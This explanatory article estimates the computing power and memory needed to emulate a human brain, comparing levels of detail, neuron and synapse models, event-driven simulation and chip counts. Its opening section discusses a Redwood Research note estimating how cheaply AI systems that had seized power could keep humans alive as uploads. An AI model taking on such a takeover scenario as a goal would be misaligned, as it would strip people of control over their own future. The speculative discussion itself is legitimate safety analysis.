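# Running human minds far more cheaply than by neuron-level simulation

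## What it means to run a human mind on a computer

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a person's mind as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on hardware that lets it behave in essentially the same way as the original. Popular writing usually calls this uploading. Nobody has yet done it for any animal, though researchers have basic models that cover nearly all the neurons of a small worm and of the fruit fly. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

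The resources needed to run a human mind could affect whether humans survive an AI takeover. AI systems that seized power and cared only slightly about human survival might still run human minds if doing so took few enough resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a short piece from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that preserving the Earth would take the most resources, keeping living bodies in shelters would take less, and keeping people only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of what the AIs would eventually command. The author warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the trillionth is a guess. He attributes much of the burden of keeping bodies alive to delays in the AIs' industrial growth, so computing needs are only part of the comparison.

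### Neurons, synapses and operations

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the cell's output away. When incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where a spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this effect as one number, the synapse's weight. Weights change with the activity of the cells on either side, and synapses also grow and die. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and think they underlie learning and memory.

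*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists much that this textbook account leaves out. Some signalling chemicals spread widely through the tissue and alter whole groups of neurons at once. Some cells exchange current directly through channels that join them. The brain's non-neuronal cells, roughly as numerous as its neurons, may also take part in processing. Much of the disagreement over the computing power needed to run a mind is about which of these a model can ignore.

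The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 count, cited by Carlsmith, of 86.1 billion give or take 8.1 billion in adult men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone really knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against complaints about sample size and method. An error of a tenth or even a half hardly matters here, since the choice of model changes the computation required by factors of thousands. Synapses matter more because there are far more of them to update. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives roughly 100 trillion, or 10^14, a little over a thousand per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed ten times as many.

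FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, measures how many additions, multiplications and similar steps on real numbers a machine performs each second. Carlsmith puts the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at around 10^14 FLOP/s. The unit leaves out memory and the speed at which data move around the machine, and a chip computes nothing while it waits for data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough review of the field since the 2008 roadmap, finds that for brains of mammalian size, memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. A FLOP/s figure for a brain is therefore closer to a minimum requirement than to a full list of the hardware needed.

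An emulation runs in real time when one second of its experience takes one second on the clock. The estimates below are all for emulations running in real time.

### Levels of detail

The number of operations needed to simulate a brain depends on what the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom, adapting a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala, distinguish eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. For most of these levels, they estimate the computing demands of simulating one human brain in real time.

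| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, and the links between them | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
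| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate pieces of each cell | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit | 10^30 | 10^9 |
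| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

Each figure in the FLOP/s column is the number of things to track, multiplied by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments (the pieces into which such a model divides each neuron), a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates per second, which gives 10^22. The metabolome adds a hundred substances in each of 10^16 compartments, raising the total to 10^25. The printed figure for spiking networks is 10^18, but its inputs of 10^15 synapses, ten operations per update and a thousand updates per second multiply to 10^19. The lower count of 10^14 synapses does give 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom call their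 inputs order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

Even so, the gaps between the rows are too large for tenfold errors to close. For arithmetic alone, a spiking network would need ten thousand of the V100 chips mentioned above, an electrophysiological model a hundred million, and a metabolic model a hundred billion.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation can leave out the small parts of a brain and still get its behaviour right if the brain has scale separation, meaning that what happens at one level of detail can be predicted without following the levels beneath it. Lasers have scale separation, so physicists can calculate how the beam grows and fades without tracking the atoms' complicated interactions with light, which happen on a very different scale. Computers have it too, so a program that imitates an old machine need only reproduce its bits and can ignore the currents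 in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, so their large motions can't be predicted without computing the small ones.

Nobody knows where the brain's dividing line lies, or whether it has one. Sandberg and Bostrom think it might fall at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They think it less likely that a model could replace individual neurons with groups. They cite an experiment which found that stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's sensory decisions, an effect that a model tracking only a group's average activity would miss. The experiment doesn't show how much of the machinery inside each neuron matters. If the brain had no dividing line, smaller-scale effects would disrupt the model at every scale, and whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

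The roadmap grew out of a Future of Humanity Institute workshop in May 2007, where the organisers polled participants on the level an emulation would need. The consensus fell between level 4 (the spiking network) and level 6 (the metabolome). Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, though mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything the cell's chemistry contributes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* notes that the three figures later writers quote from the roadmap, 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, are the demands of levels 4, 5 and 6.

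The poll deserves little weight. It was informal, and the respondents had accepted an invitation to discuss how to make brain emulation work, so they were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. The thirteen participants thanked by name include an economist and several philosophers. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether simulating neurons is enough or a model must include molecular detail, and they think only experiments can settle the question.

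Moving up the table saves computing power but takes more understanding of the brain. Simulating molecules relies on well-known mechanics but needs an impossibly large computer. Simulating brain regions could need only a small one, but it requires knowing what each region computes, which neuroscientists mostly do not know. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run at a finer level than later ones, because at first nobody will know what is safe to leave out. A superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, might supply some of the missing understanding.

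### Emulation and simulation

Calling a model an "emulation" claims more than calling it a "simulation", and the difference affects how much computation the model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues, who take the distinction from the 2008 roadmap, count a model as a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs and starting conditions, however it works internally. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

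Sandberg and Bostrom put this formally. Suppose that a system has an internal state x(t), that a rule f updates this state from the current input I, and that a function g turns it into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X, update rule F and output function G, simulates the first if, when it starts from nearly the same state, it gives the same outputs for the same series of inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a system that works quite differently inside and matches the outputs only because G was cleverly chosen.

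No model of a brain could strictly meet even the weaker definition for long. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until the model no longer matches the original, and a network of only three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulated person might then say something that the original would not have said but could have. This standard also requires less computation, because precision finer than the noise is unnecessary.

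Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly on familiar topics, but a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the work on the report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense "brain simulators", since they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture.

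A simulation can leave out the brain's inner workings, so it can need far less computation. Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, for a machine to perform tasks as well as a brain does, but such a machine need not reproduce any particular person.

The distinction between emulation and simulation also depends on the level of detail. A faithful spiking network emulates a brain at level 4, but compared with a level 5 model it is only a simulation, because nothing in it corresponds to the ion channels. Calling a model an emulation therefore doesn't establish how good it is. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline called a "minimal brain emulation", which covers features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the presence of plasticity. They stress that a model could meet this baseline and still be a poor likeness.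 Fidelity, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the living original, has to be measured separately.

### Less work, a simpler model, or a faster clock

Claims that a mind could run a thousand or a million times more cheaply can refer to quite different savings, each with its own risk to the person.

A programmer can compute the same model with less work. The roadmap's figure for spiking networks is based on updating every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. Software that reached the same result without the idle updates would use fewer operations without changing the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that such shortcuts could drastically reduce the computation needed to update the brain's state, but they do not estimate by how much.

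Using a simpler model saves computation in a different way, by leaving out detail. By the roadmap's figures, going from electrophysiology to a spiking network reduces the computation ten-thousandfold, but it leaves out the ion channels. The result is the same person only if the simpler neurons capture everything that matters about those channels. Replacing a whole brain region with a program that gives the same responses also leaves out detail, as does training a model to imitate someone from recordings. Justifying any of these simplifications requires either scale separation or some argument that matching outward behaviour is enough.

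Running an emulation faster does not reduce the computation it needs. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the prospect that uploads on faster hardware could think much faster than biological humans. Suppose an emulation needs 10^18 operations for each second of subjective time, meaning time as the emulated mind experiences it. A machine that delivers 10^21 FLOP/s, and can put all of them to use, would run a thousand subjective seconds per real second, but each would still take 10^18 operations. Running the emulation slower does not reduce the computation either. A 10^15 FLOP/s machine has a thousandth of the speed needed for real time, so it would take eighty thousand years to compute eighty years of life, with the same number of operations per subjective year. Better hardware lowers the cost of running a mind only by making each operation cheaper,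 and it does so for crude and detailed models alike.

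## Running the same neuron-level model with less computation

How much computation a program saves by skipping idle updates depends on the model it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing demands of two models, one close to the minimum for a network of spiking neurons and another, which they call moderately complex, that is detailed enough to serve as a baseline.

### The baseline model

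The moderately complex model divides each neuron into five connected compartments. In each one, it solves the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Current crosses the membrane through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. The channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage, and the currents in turn change the voltage. No simple formula gives later voltages, so the program recalculates everything in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or ten thousand times per simulated second.

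The synapses follow a model by Tsodyks and Markram, which gives each synapse a limited stock of resources. Every spike uses up part of the stock, which then recovers, so a synapse that has just transmitted several spikes affects the next cell differently from one that has been inactive. These changes, called short-term plasticity, last from milliseconds to seconds.

A 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives this model's computing requirements for each neuron and synapse, quoting the data tables that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their review. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists the memo's author as the user djbinder. The detailed calculations are in an appendix written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The author calls the appendices less polished than the main text, so the calculations are worth redoing.

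Simulating one neuron takes 345 operations per step, or 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s. One synapse takes eight operations per step, or 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s. The 86 billion neurons therefore need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s and the 170 trillion synapses need 1.36 × 10^19. The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses.

The number of synapses is the least certain input. The most precise count that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Their range for the whole brain is 100 to 1,000 trillion, which would put the total computation between about 8 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

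Even this baseline is a simplified model. It needs about a seven-hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated for electrophysiological models, largely because it has 430 billion compartments and the roadmap assumed 10^15. Zanichelli and colleagues think five compartments per neuron can probably capture the computing that dendrites do, but warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds.

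Zanichelli and colleagues also left long-term plasticity out of the baseline, so the emulated person couldn't learn or form new memories. The model's synapses don't grow or disappear, and their lasting strength doesn't depend on which of the two cells fires first or on the calcium that enters the cell. Its neurons don't adjust all their synapses together to keep their activity within bounds, as real neurons do. The model also omits non-neuronal cells and widely spreading signalling chemicals. According to the memo, an emulation without long-term plasticity would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

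The less computationally demanding of the two models treats each neuron as a single point with one voltage, which leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. Each spike produces a current in the next cell that rises and fades in a fixed shape. Such a neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s, at most about a hundredth of the computation the five-compartment neuron needs. But if the program updates every synapse at every step, the simpler neuron barely lowers the total, because synapses account for nearly all the computation.

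### Skipping idle synapses

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest. The baseline program updates each synapse ten thousand times a second, so more than 99.9% of its updates occur when no spike has arrived.

Event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Three quantities describe the state of a Tsodyks-Markram synapse: the share of its stock that the next spike will release, the stock that remains, and the current still flowing into the receiving cell. Between spikes, each of them returns towards a resting value at a rate proportional to its distance from that value. If s is one of these quantities, s₀ its resting value and τ the time constant of its return, then after an interval Δt

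s(t + Δt) = s₀ + (s(t) − s₀) × e^(−Δt/τ).

This formula is exact for an interval of any length, so the program can ignore a synapse for a whole second and then bring it up to date in one calculation. When a spike arrives, the program looks up the time since the last one and applies the formula to all three quantities. It then updates the release share, subtracts what the spike used from the stock, and passes the new current to the receiving cell. The program still needs that cell's total incoming current at every step, but it can keep one running total for all the currents that fade at the same rate, without revisiting the synapses they came from.

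In the memo's appendix, one such event takes about 93 operations, rounded to 100. The three exponentials take about 75, the spike's effect on the synapse 6, delivering the current 2, and bookkeeping about 10. The total comes from listing the steps, since nobody appears to have published a count. NEST, an established program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, updates this kind of synapse with the same sequence of steps.

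At one spike a second, simulating a synapse now takes 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, so all 170 trillion synapses take 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Simulating the neurons still takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because the variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations change continuously and the program has to keep updating them. The total falls to 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 44 times less than the baseline. Neurons made up about 2% of the original computation, so the saving could not exceed 47-fold even if the synapses took no computation.

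| Average firing rate | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no skipping | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^19 | none |
| 1 spike a second | 1.7 × 10^16 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 44-fold |
| 3 spikes a second | 5.1 × 10^16 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 40-fold |
| 10 spikes a second | 1.7 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 30-fold |
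| 20 spikes a second | 3.4 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^17 | 22-fold |

The saving therefore doesn't depend much on how fast neurons fire. Some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 spikes a second during a task, but if the whole brain did so all the time, the total computation would only double.

Real programs would save less. Handling scattered events is slower than reading through memory in order, so the appendix multiplies the synaptic work by three, which reduces the saving to about 40-fold. Sending spikes between thousands of chips would reduce it further, by an amount that nobody has measured at this scale. The appendix estimates a saving of 10- to 50-fold, although its own figures for the baseline allow at most 47-fold.

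Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that event-driven synapses cut the total computation by several orders of magnitude even when the five-compartment neurons are still updated at every time step. But the per-neuron and per-synapse figures that the memo quotes from their tables imply a 47-fold saving, which is less than two orders of magnitude. A saving of several orders of magnitude is more plausible for the point-neuron model, whose neurons need so little computation that they hardly limit it.

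Another of their figures does agree with the recalculated total. They put the mouse brain's demand at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron across the two models. This range must exclude idle updates, because a thousand synapses at 80,000 FLOP/s each would take 80 million FLOP/s. Multiplying this range by 86 billion human neurons gives 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the upper end is close to the event-driven total for the five-compartment model.

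The saving also depends on what the model contains. If each neuron needed 500 compartments, with the same computation per compartment, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and skipping idle synapses would save only about a third of the total.

Adding the missing long-term plasticity could also make the reduction in computation smaller. Rules that act only when two cells fire close together in time add very little computation, but some models of learning track the calcium level at each synapse, which changes continuously. Based on the appendix's figures, updating the calcium level a hundred times a second would add about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But calcium can rise within about a millisecond, and following this rise might require updating a thousand times a second. That would add 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, over four times as much as the rest of the event-driven simulation uses.

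### Precision, pruning and the memory limit

Neuron-level simulations usually store each number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. Using 16 bits gives about three, which is probably enough for most of a synapse's state, given how noisy real synapses are. Some quantities need more. A voltage just below the firing threshold could round up into a spike, and a running total of many tiny changes in a synapse's strength could lose each change to rounding, so the strength would never change. Using 16 bits doesn't reduce the number of operations, but a chip can perform about twice as many each second.

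The memo gives these demands in H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies began buying in large numbers in 2023. An H100 performs 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second on its general-purpose cores. Its separate tensor cores are much faster, but they do only dense matrix multiplication, which AI models need and brain simulations mostly don't. Zanichelli and colleagues judged the human baseline to be within reach of xAI's Colossus, a cluster that began with 100,000 H100s, but they compared it with a peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s, which counts the tensor cores. On the general-purpose cores, the baseline would need 209,000 H100s, about twice as many as Colossus had at first.

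Moving data would be a worse problem for the baseline than arithmetic. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, so reading 170 trillion of them ten thousand times a second means moving 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) every second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the synapses would take nine million chips. The appendix assumes that better use of each chip's fast local storage might cut that number tenfold, to 900,000. Event-driven simulation avoids most of this traffic because it reads a synapse only when a spike arrives.

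Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce memory use. The machine must store an idle synapse's strength, transmitter stock and target in case a spike arrives. The baseline's 16 bytes per synapse consist of three 32-bit numbers and the 32-bit address of the target. Halving the precision shrinks the numbers but not the address, since rounding an address would send the spike to the wrong cell. Simulating long-term plasticity roughly doubles the state stored per synapse.

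| What the machine stores | Bytes per synapse | Total memory (petabytes) | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 32-bit numbers | 16 | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| Baseline, 16-bit numbers | 10 | 1.7 | 21,000 |
| With long-term plasticity, 32-bit numbers | 32 | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| With long-term plasticity kept at 32 bits, the rest at 16 | 26 | 4.4 | 55,000 |

The baseline row fits the review's figures. Zanichelli and colleagues give 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, and at 30 kilobytes each, 86 billion human neurons would need about 2.6 petabytes.

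The memo's main estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for one person in real time, with a central figure of 20,000. The upper end assumes that 16-bit storage shrinks everything by about a third, including the plasticity data. According to the appendix, these data may have to stay at 32 bits, which would put the upper end closer to 55,000. The lower and central figures depend on pruning (deleting the weakest synapses), which saves both memory and computation.

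Pruning saves memory by leaving out weak synapses, which greatly outnumber strong ones. The appendix suggests that removing the weakest 50% to 90% could cut memory by a factor of two to ten, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. Unlike event-driven updating, pruning changes the model. Many weak inputs arriving together can still make a cell fire, and learning might later have strengthened some of the removed synapses. Without pruning, the estimate for a model that can learn stays at 40,000 chips or more.

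The appendix also understates two other demands. It gives about 5,000 H100s for arithmetic, but it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, and the corrected figure is about 9,000. Memory speed could also limit the simulation as much as memory size does, although the appendix concludes that reading from memory stops being a constraint once the simulation is event-driven. At one spike per neuron per second, the synapses need about 11 petabytes of reading and writing each second. Scattered access reaches only 10% to 30% of a chip's top memory speed, so this would take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, and three times as many at three spikes a second.

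Chip makers have improved arithmetic much faster than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. In their comparison, the American supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would still hold the 32-bit baseline twice over, and its 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s is more than five times the event-driven total. Judged only by memory and processing speed, it could run the baseline in real time. The obstacle would be getting data to its processors quickly enough, and writing the software to do it.

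### Simulations at the scale of a human brain

The simulations that researchers have run are much slower than these calculations suggest. Senk (2026) recounts how one widely used test, a 2014 model of the cortex beneath less than a square millimetre of brain surface, set off a race among builders of brain-inspired computers. The model contains every neuron and synapse in that patch, so it avoids the uncertainties of scaling a network down. It is also demanding for its size, because larger models are less densely connected. But success with one patch doesn't show that thousands of chips can exchange spikes fast enough to run a whole brain.

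Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum on Japan's K computer (Zanichelli and colleagues date the work to 2021). The cerebellum lies at the back of the brain and contains most of the brain's neurons but a much smaller share of its synapses. The model had 68 billion simple leaky neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on 82,944 of the computer's nodes, 578 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took nearly ten minutes to simulate. The researchers tested the model on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its main output cells changed their firing within the range seen in animals.

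Lu and colleagues then simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. They used leaky point neurons with four types of receptor. At average firing rates between 7 and 30 spikes a second, the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. This is far slower than the memo's estimate for 20,000 newer chips, even though the simulation used simpler neurons than the baseline and less than a third as many synapses.

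Arithmetic probably wasn't the simulation's bottleneck. At 7 spikes a second, its synapses would handle about 3.3 × 10^14 events each second of simulated time. At 100 operations per event, running in real time would have needed only about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s from each GPU, less than a twentieth of what an H100 provides. The running time also varied by less than a factor of two while the firing rate varied by more than four, which suggests that much of that time went to work that has to happen whether or not neurons fire. Lu and colleagues had already designed an algorithm to balance the load and reduce traffic between GPUs. The cluster had 16 gigabytes of memory per GPU, which is less than five bytes per synapse, so it could not have held the baseline's 16 bytes per synapse.

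Neither simulation reproduced a particular person's brain at the level of individual synapses. Lu and colleagues took the density of neurons from MRI scans and the likelihood of connections between regions from a related scanning method, at a resolution of three millimetres. They then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those from a real brain scan, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But a network with quite different wiring between its cells could produce much the same signals. A model of one individual would also have to store that person's actual connections. By the memo's estimate, these would take about 100 bits per synapse, or about two petabytes in total, which is roughly nine times the memory of Lu and colleagues' cluster.

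## Simpler models of the neuron

Once a program stops updating idle synapses, about 95% of the remaining arithmetic goes into simulating the neurons themselves. Any further large reduction has to come from simpler neuron models, which leave out some of what happens inside the cell.

### Signals in, signals out

A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that produced the same output signals from the same inputs could therefore replace the neuron, even if it contained none of the neuron's chemistry. Carlsmith bases what he calls the mechanistic method on this idea, adding up the FLOP/s needed to reproduce the transmission of spikes across synapses, each neuron's firing, learning, and any other signalling that matters.

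By this argument, a model can summarise a cell's chemistry but cannot always leave it out. A neuron's response to a signal depends on its internal state, which past signals have shaped. If a protein that the cell makes today will change how it fires next month, a faithful model must reproduce that effect, though one slowly changing number might be enough. Neuroscientists disagree about how many such numbers a model neuron needs and how complicated the rules for updating them must be.

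### Three models of a firing neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the point neuron described earlier, and its voltage V follows one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t).

I is the total current arriving from synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to when no current arrives, and τ sets how fast it returns. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the programmer has to add a rule that records a spike and sets V to a reset value when V reaches a threshold.

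This neuron needs 5 to 13 operations per simulated millisecond, by a 2004 count from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He thought modellers should avoid it, because it can't reproduce some basic habits of cortical cells. Many of them, for instance, fire quickly when an input starts and then slow down. His own model adds a second variable, u:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bv − u).

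When the voltage v reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets v to c and adds d to u. Once the voltage is high enough, the squared term makes it climb faster and faster, so the equation itself produces the upstroke of the spike. The variable u stands for the slower currents that pull the voltage back down. Because every spike raises u, a cell that has just fired several times is harder to excite, and its firing slows. With different values of a, b, c and d, the model imitates different types of cell. Simulating one millisecond of a cell's activity takes 13 operations.

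The five-compartment baseline solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in every compartment. In these equations, the threshold, the shape of the spike and the pause after it follow from the behaviour of the ion channels instead of from these rules. Simulating one compartment for a tenth of a millisecond takes 120 operations, about 90 times as many as Izhikevich's model needs. Izhikevich claims that the extra detail mostly adds nothing, because a change of coordinates turns a whole class of Hodgkin-Huxley models into his.

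Simple models predict living neurons fairly well. Carlsmith's table of results includes Gerstner and Naud (2009), in which an integrate-and-fire model with a movable threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, and 81.6% of an interneuron's. Real neurons don't respond to the same input identically twice, so no model could predict every spike. But noise can't account for the whole gap, because a 2012 review by the same two researchers counted only the predictable spikes and still put simple models at 60% to 82% for pyramidal cells. A higher score, 96% of spikes to within two milliseconds, came from predicting the spikes of a more detailed model rather than a living cell. Many of these experiments also inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

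### The whole brain's firing decisions

Carlsmith multiplies the compute required by several neuron models by 10^11 neurons. He relies on Izhikevich's counts for the second and third rows and says he hasn't verified them.

| Model of the firing decision | Operations per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
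| Izhikevich neuron | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | about 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| The detailed neuron itself | perhaps 10^10 | 1 ms | perhaps 10^24 |

The last row is probably far too high. Carlsmith got it by multiplying the row above by a thousand, because the deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed neuron. But running time is a poor measure of how many operations a model needs, since graphics chips handle a neural network's matrix multiplications far more efficiently than a processor solves a cell's differential equations. At the baseline's rate of 69 operations per compartment per step, a neuron with 500 compartments needs about 3.5 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's last row implies 10^13, roughly 30,000 times as much. Extra types of ion channel might explain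 a factor of ten. The detailed neuron would then need around 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and imitating it with the deep network would save no arithmetic.

Carlsmith estimates that firing decisions take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, though he thinks the upper figure, which assumes a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, is overkill. He gets the same range for synapses by assuming 10^14 to 10^15 of them, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. His firing rates are lower than most earlier writers assumed, largely because spikes use so much energy. He cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He expects learning to fit within the same range and other signalling to add little, so his overall estimate is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

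The 10^15 FLOP/s that he considers more likely than not to be enough lies within that range, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He asks only what a generic human brain can do, and explicitly leaves out consciousness and continuity with a particular person. He based his figures on conversations with more than 30 experts, whom he didn't choose as a representative sample and who he suspects leaned towards low numbers.

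An emulation of a particular person has to keep that person's synapses, so simplifying only the neurons doesn't bring the computation down to 10^15. The table below uses the baseline's 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and assumes that each neuron spikes once per second and that idle synapses aren't updated.

| Neurons | Synapses | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
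|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five compartments | Short-term plasticity | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| Izhikevich | Short-term plasticity | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Izhikevich | One fixed weight | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^15 |

Replacing the neurons with simpler models cuts the total arithmetic 17-fold, and the synapses then account for most of it. Reducing each synapse to a single addition per spike brings the total saving to about 240-fold, but the synapse no longer weakens with repeated use or recovers afterwards, and it delivers its current all at once. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the time course of the current or leave it out, while another stressed that one kind of receptor makes a neuron's behaviour much more complicated. Memory use falls much less, because the model must still store each synapse's strength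 and target.

### Dendrites as a source of complexity

The NMDA receptor lets through a long-lasting current that varies with the local voltage. The best-known evidence that single neurons are complicated depends on this receptor. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it fired. The network they needed had seven layers with 128 channels each, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

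In the first version of their preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a single unit captures an integrate-and-fire neuron. When they removed the NMDA currents from their cortical neuron model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to match it. The complexity therefore seems to come from what NMDA receptors do in the dendrites. According to *In the Spotlight*, a note from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, matching one cortical neuron takes 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. The note does not establish which of the neuron's abilities a living brain uses.

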